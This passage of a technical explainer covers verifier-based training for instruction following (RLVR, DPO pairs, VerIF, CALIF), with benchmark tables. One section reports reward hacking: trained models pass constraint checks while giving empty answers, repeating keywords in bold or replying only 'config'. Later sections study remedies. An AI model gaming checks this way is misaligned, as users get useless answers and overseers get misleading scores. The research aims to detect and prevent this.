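| Released model (DPO, then the original RLVR stage) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| DPO, then RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The constraint-trained model scored 11.1 points higher than the DPO version on IFEval but 12.2 points lower on AlpacaEval 2, losing more than half of what DPO had added there. Its scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge) fell only slightly.

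The IFEval gain is weak evidence of improvement on unfamiliar constraints, because the training data included IFEval's own constraint types. IFBench is a better test, since none of its constraint types were in the training data. The IFBench score rose by 19.1 points, far more than chance would explain. In the benchmark's "words" category, the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1.

AlpacaEval's prompts are mostly ordinary requests. For example, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* found an explicit length limit in only 3 of the 805 prompts. The lower score therefore suggests that training on constraints also changed how the model responds to prompts without them.

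### Labelling pairs for DPO

Verifiers can label pairs for DPO as well as provide the reward in RLVR. The developer collects responses in advance and uses verifiers to mark some as chosen and others as rejected.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, automated the production of such pairs. Their method, AutoIF, has a language model write the verifiers as well as the responses:

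1. People write a small set of constraints, and the model adds variations.
2. For each constraint, the model writes several verifiers and some test cases.
3. The system runs every verifier on every test case. It keeps only verifiers that get more than half of the test cases right, and test cases that more than half of the verifiers get right.
4. The model translates each verifier back into a written constraint. If this contradicts the original constraint, the system discards it.
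5. The system attaches the constraints to real user requests, and the model writes responses. A response that passes more than half of the verifiers can be the chosen one in a pair, and a response that passes none can be the rejected one.

Some requests and constraints make no sense together, such as a news article with a limit of two words. The model therefore also rates how well each request, constraint and response fit together, and the system drops any combination that scores below 8 out of 10. Without this filter, DPO could train the model to favour a two-word response to a request for an article.

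Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on data from two different models. These are its loose, prompt-level scores on IFEval:

| Training | Data from Qwen2-72B | Data from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| SFT on passing responses | 44.5% | 52.9% |
| SFT, then DPO on prepared pairs | 44.7% | 59.3% |
| SFT, then DPO on new pairs from the model itself | 46.6% | 59.5% |

Which model produced the data mattered far more than whether the pairs were prepared or new. Dong and colleagues conclude that new pairs work better, but the leads of 1.9 and 0.2 points are well within the margin of error for 541 prompts. DPO may have helped only with constraints that code can check. With GPT-4's data, DPO on prepared pairs raised the SFT model's IFEval score by 6.4 points but lowered its average on FollowBench, where an LLM judge grades broader constraints, from 55.1 to 54.4.

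### Which pairs help?

In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) generated 48,000 prompts with combinations of 23 checkable constraints and compared different kinds of preference pairs. Pairs with a large difference in quality usually worked better than pairs with a small one, but a mixture of both was often best. Prompts of moderate difficulty also worked better than very hard ones, even when the test itself was complex.

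They also tested pairs in which both responses start with the same text and then diverge. If $s$ is the shared opening and $z$ the rest of the response, then

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi(s \mid x) + \log \pi(z \mid x, s).$$

When two responses share an opening, the term for that opening is the same for both, so it cancels in the DPO margin. Suppose a prompt forbids commas and the responses are identical until one of them uses a comma in the third sentence. The margin then depends only on the text from that point on. Shared openings brought small but consistent gains and made training more stable in difficult set-ups.

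Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* that labels based on the number of constraints met can be misleading. Suppose one response meets a word limit and a format but leaves out a keyword, while another includes the keyword but breaks the other two constraints. The first would be the chosen response, and DPO would partly train the model to leave out keywords. Pyatkin and colleagues avoided this by requiring the chosen response to meet every constraint.

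### Changing the label by adding a length limit

Developers can also add constraints to pairs that people have already labelled. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* does this with word limits. Suppose an annotator preferred a 200-word reply to a 120-word one. The method makes two new pairs from this:

- With a limit of 210 words, both replies fit, so the 200-word reply is still the chosen one.
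- With a limit between 120 and 200 words, such as 150, the preferred reply is too long, so the labels swap.

If the annotator preferred the shorter reply, both new pairs keep the original labels. The researchers also trained the model on the original pairs, so the same two replies appeared with different labels depending on the limit.

They then added a word limit to AlpacaEval's prompts and counted any response over the limit as a loss. Otherwise, a judge compared it with a response from a strong model, without seeing the limit. The last column here is calculated from the other two:

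| Training of Llama 2 70B | Responses over the limit | Win rate | Win rate among responses within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14.0% |
| DPO with the new pairs added | 7.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |

The overall win rate tripled almost entirely because fewer responses lost automatically. Among responses within the limit, the three models did about equally well.

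Ordinary responses showed little sign of damage. On the standard AlpacaEval 2, without added limits, the Llama 2 model's win rate was 9.9% with the new pairs and 8.6% without them. Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate fell from 25.8% to 22.7%, but its length-controlled win rate barely changed. One likely reason is that people wrote all the replies in these pairs as real answers to the requests, so the model would rarely learn from a reply like "Tiramisu: delicious!"

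### Rewarding new responses

RLVR gives the developer less control over the responses the model learns from, because the model generates them during training. Pyatkin and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses, 16 in their experiments, and verifiers score each one. GRPO then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

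Suppose a prompt has three constraints and four responses meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 of them. The average is 2, so training encourages the response that met all three and discourages the one that met a single constraint. If every response gets the same score, the reward provides no training signal for that group. GRPO therefore needs a model that passes at least occasionally. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that two SFT models did over 20% better on IFEval with 64 attempts per prompt than with one, so there were successful responses to reinforce.

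Variety in the training data helped. Pyatkin and colleagues got better results on IFEval and IFBench by training with up to five or six constraints per prompt, although IFEval uses at most three and IFBench at most two. For constraints that include a number, such as a maximum number of sentences, training on a wider range of values than the test used worked about as well as training on the test's own range, and often better.

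Pyatkin and colleagues also applied RLVR directly to a pretrained Qwen2.5 7B, using a prompt format that asks the model to reason before answering. It reached 53.7 on IFBench, higher than the constraint-trained Tülu model, so a developer who looked only at IFBench would have picked it. But it scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on GSM8K, which they attribute to the lack of other fine-tuning.

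### DPO against GRPO on the same prompts

To compare the two uses of verifiers directly, Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B on the same prompts and constraints with each method. For DPO, they collected responses from five other models and built pairs for 31,751 prompts. These are strict scores:

| Starting model | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT version | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
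| SFT version | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| DPO version | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| DPO version | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO clearly led on IFEval, by 9 to 10 points. Its leads of 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench are well within the margin of error of about 7 points, so the experiment doesn't show that GRPO was better on unfamiliar constraints.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table of training stages, which probably uses loose scoring. Pyatkin and colleagues don't say which scoring they used, but their table gives the released Tülu 3 model 82.4 on IFEval. Peng and colleagues tested the same model and got 79.7 with strict scoring and 82.8 with loose scoring. Comparing the two sets of scores directly would make it look as if further DPO had lowered the DPO version's score from 81.1 to 79.7.

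Peng and colleagues report a strict score of 68.4 for the SFT version. DPO raised that score by about 8.5 points and GRPO by about 17.4. Scoring rules probably don't explain all the differences between the two tables. The GRPO model that started from the DPO version scores 30.6 on IFBench here, while the constraint-trained model in the stage table scores 44.6, so the training runs probably differed too.

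The comparison also changed more than the training method. GRPO learned from Tülu's own responses, while DPO learned from those of other models. Those models often failed in the same places. Even the best of them, Qwen-72B, met every constraint on only 26% of the prompts, and 54% of the fully correct cases had just one constraint. The DPO runs also used a $\beta$ of 5, which with the standard loss would make a pair lose almost all its weight once training had widened the log-probability gap between its two responses by 1. Pairs written by Tülu, or a different $\beta$, might have narrowed GRPO's lead.

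Researchers are still developing both approaches. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes RLVR, repeated rounds of DPO, and preference methods that work on individual tokens.

### Passing the check without answering

In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' training prompts, the model must work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit, in a response with at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, four keywords and five uses of the word "interview". An over-trained model kept repeating the four keywords and "interview" in bold and did not attempt the calculation. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward but does worse at what the reward was meant to measure.

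Leading models can produce similar responses. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answer quoted earlier, "No. 0 1 2 3 4," in a test by Yoon and colleagues, who measured both constraint satisfaction and response quality on IFBench. The frontier models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. A lack of general ability doesn't explain this pattern, because every model they also tested without constraints answered well, and adding constraints lowered quality most in the models that met the most constraints.

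This pattern alone doesn't show that RLVR caused the problem, because the companies' models differ in many ways. Olmo 3 allows a closer comparison, since its developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the RLVR checkpoint met more constraints than the DPO checkpoint but gave worse answers. Olmo 3's RLVR stage covered other tasks too, so constraint rewards may not be the only cause.

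Yoon and colleagues then ran RLVR on constraints alone, using 95,373 prompts. Quality fell in all five set-ups: Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without reasoning, and the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a constraint is difficult, but that can't explain all of it. On prompts where a model passed both before and after RLVR, its quality rating fell by 1.26 points on average. In one case, the user wanted an explanation of some code, with no word used more than five times. Before RLVR, Qwen3 1.7B wrote a short, useful explanation that met the constraint, and the judge gave it 7 out of 10. Afterwards, its entire response was "config", which also passed but got 1.

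If two responses both meet the constraints, a verifier gives them the same reward even if only one includes an explanation, so the reward doesn't encourage explanations. Short responses also contain fewer words that could break a constraint. When Qwen3 1.7B was trained on constraint checks, its average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

### Adding a preference reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy is to have a general reward model, trained on preferences, score each response as well. If $V$ is the verifier reward and $S$ the reward model's score, the final reward is

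$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. If meeting a constraint is worth 1, a response that meets it gets 2 if it is good and 0.5 if it is poor. A response that fails the constraint gets 0, however good it is.

| Training of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
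|---|---|---|---|
| DPO version | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| RLVR with verifiers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| RLVR with verifiers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model prevented most of the fall on AlpacaEval 2, but the model kept less than half of its gain on IFEval and about a quarter of its gain on IFBench. These results may be partly due to shorter training, since Pyatkin and colleagues report the combined version after 1,100 steps, while their runs typically lasted about 2,000.

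This approach requires running a reward model during training, and the language model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. AlpacaEval 2 might not reveal this, because its LLM judge may share some of the reward model's preferences.

### Mixing code with an LLM judge

Peng and colleagues' method, VerIF, extends the reward to constraints that code can't check. Code checks length, format and keywords, which they call hard constraints. An LLM judge, QwQ-32B, checks soft constraints such as style and content. Each check gives 1 if the response meets all the constraints of its kind and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores. A response with the right length and keywords but the wrong style therefore gets 0.5.

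Before training, they tested each kind of check on pairs of responses where one followed the instruction better. When the worse response broke a hard constraint, code identified the better response 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it broke a soft constraint, the figures were 13.2% and 48.1%. (Some are far below 50%, presumably because a tie counted as a mistake.)

To build the training data, Peng and colleagues took existing instructions with responses and had a model list constraints that each response already met. A prompt is therefore unlikely to contain constraints that can't all be met together. The resulting 22,000 prompts have an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints are soft.

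They trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with different rewards. Besides strict IFEval scores, the table gives results on CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraint types:

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| LLM judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| LLM judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 70.0 |
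| Code and LLM judge (VerIF) | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| VerIF with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge | 76.9 | 71.0 |

Training with code checks alone improved the model on IFEval but apparently made it worse on CFBench, where many constraints depend on meaning. The training data had so many soft constraints that the code checks missed most of the prompts' requirements. QwQ-32B, which reasons before it answers, worked better as a judge than the larger Qwen2.5-72B, perhaps because the judge had to check all the soft constraints at once.

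VerIF raised Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0, but this doesn't show that it solves the problem Pyatkin and colleagues found. VerIF started from the SFT version, while their model had already gone through DPO, so its score could fall much further. The released Tülu 3 model scored 39.9 on the same test. VerIF also doesn't directly check whether a response answers the request. Its soft constraints probably help with this, because a list of keywords would fail most requirements about style and content.

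Peng and colleagues ran QwQ-32B as the judge on eight GPUs, and computing rewards still took about 80% of each training step's time. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on QwQ-32B's verdicts. This smaller judge needed only one GPU and took less time per batch, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval and 70.0 on CFBench.

### CALIF's likelihood band

Yoon and colleagues tried to protect quality without a judge or a reward model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response $y$, given a request $x$ and constraints $c$, is proportional to

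$$p(y \mid x) \times p(c \mid x, y).$$

The term $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the response $y$ meets the constraints $c$, which the verifiers check. Ordinary RLVR leaves out $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the response if the user had made only the request $x$, without the constraints. For example, $p(y \mid x)$ is low when the user asks for an explanation of a function and the response is "Config".

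A developer could simply add a bonus for likely text, measured by the average log-probability per token under the model from before RLVR. As described earlier, this backfired, because repetitive text is also very likely. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, instead rewards responses within a band. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the full prompt and one to the request alone. Both are scored as answers to the request alone, which gives a lower bound $\ell_0$ and an upper bound $\ell_1$. During training, a response with average log-probability $\ell$ and verifier reward $V$ gets

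$$r = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } V > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

(If the lower bound happens to exceed the upper one, there is no bonus, and only responses above $\ell_1$ lose their reward.)

Suppose the band runs from −1.5 to −0.9 and three responses meet every constraint, so $V$ is 1. A bare list of keywords at −5.0 gets 1, a proper answer at −1.2 gets 1.1, and a repetitive response at −0.4 gets 0. The 0.1 bonus can have a large effect when most responses pass, because GRPO normally divides each score's difference from the group's average by the spread of scores in the group. This may be why CALIF preserved quality with every bonus tested, from 0.001 to 1.

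These are averages over the five set-ups, with loose, prompt-level scores on IFBench and quality ratings out of 10 from GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| RLVR with verifiers only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality at its starting level but achieved only 43% of ordinary RLVR's gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of the constraints that only ordinary RLVR met may have been the hardest to combine with a good answer. In the judge's direct comparisons with ordinary RLVR, CALIF's responses had a win rate of 78.1% across the five set-ups.

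Experiments with Qwen3 1.7B show what each part of the method does:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| RLVR with verifiers only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Likelihood bonus without a band | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
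| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, the model again wrote very short responses, and without the upper bound it wrote longer ones that the judge rated lower. A stronger KL penalty was not a good substitute. When Yoon and colleagues raised it until ordinary RLVR no longer reduced quality, constraint satisfaction was 23.0%, barely above the starting point.

CALIF also improved results on requirements that no verifier had checked in training. Yoon and colleagues compared the models on nine measures from AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench in each of the five set-ups, for a total of 45 comparisons. CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of them, and ordinary RLVR in only 14. For Tülu 3 8B, ordinary RLVR lowered ComplexBench's score for useful and factually correct answers from 58.9 to 50.0, while CALIF left it almost unchanged at 58.6. Ordinary RLVR beat CALIF in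 four of the 45 comparisons, all on ComplexBench's format constraints, which most resemble the training data.

Paying for an LLM judge during training did not clearly produce a better model. Yoon and colleagues replaced the likelihood band with a bonus for responses that a judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated above its average:

| Model | Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
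| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Verifiers and judge | 26.9% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3 4B with reasoning | CALIF | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3 4B with reasoning | Verifiers and judge | 41.0% | 5.32 |

The judge's advantage in quality may be partly an artefact, because the judge used the same grading instructions in training as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the evaluation. CALIF needs no second model and adds at most one extra calculation per response, but it depends on a starting model that already answers requests reasonably well, since that model's responses set the band. Yoon and colleagues tested CALIF only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well it would work on models the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.
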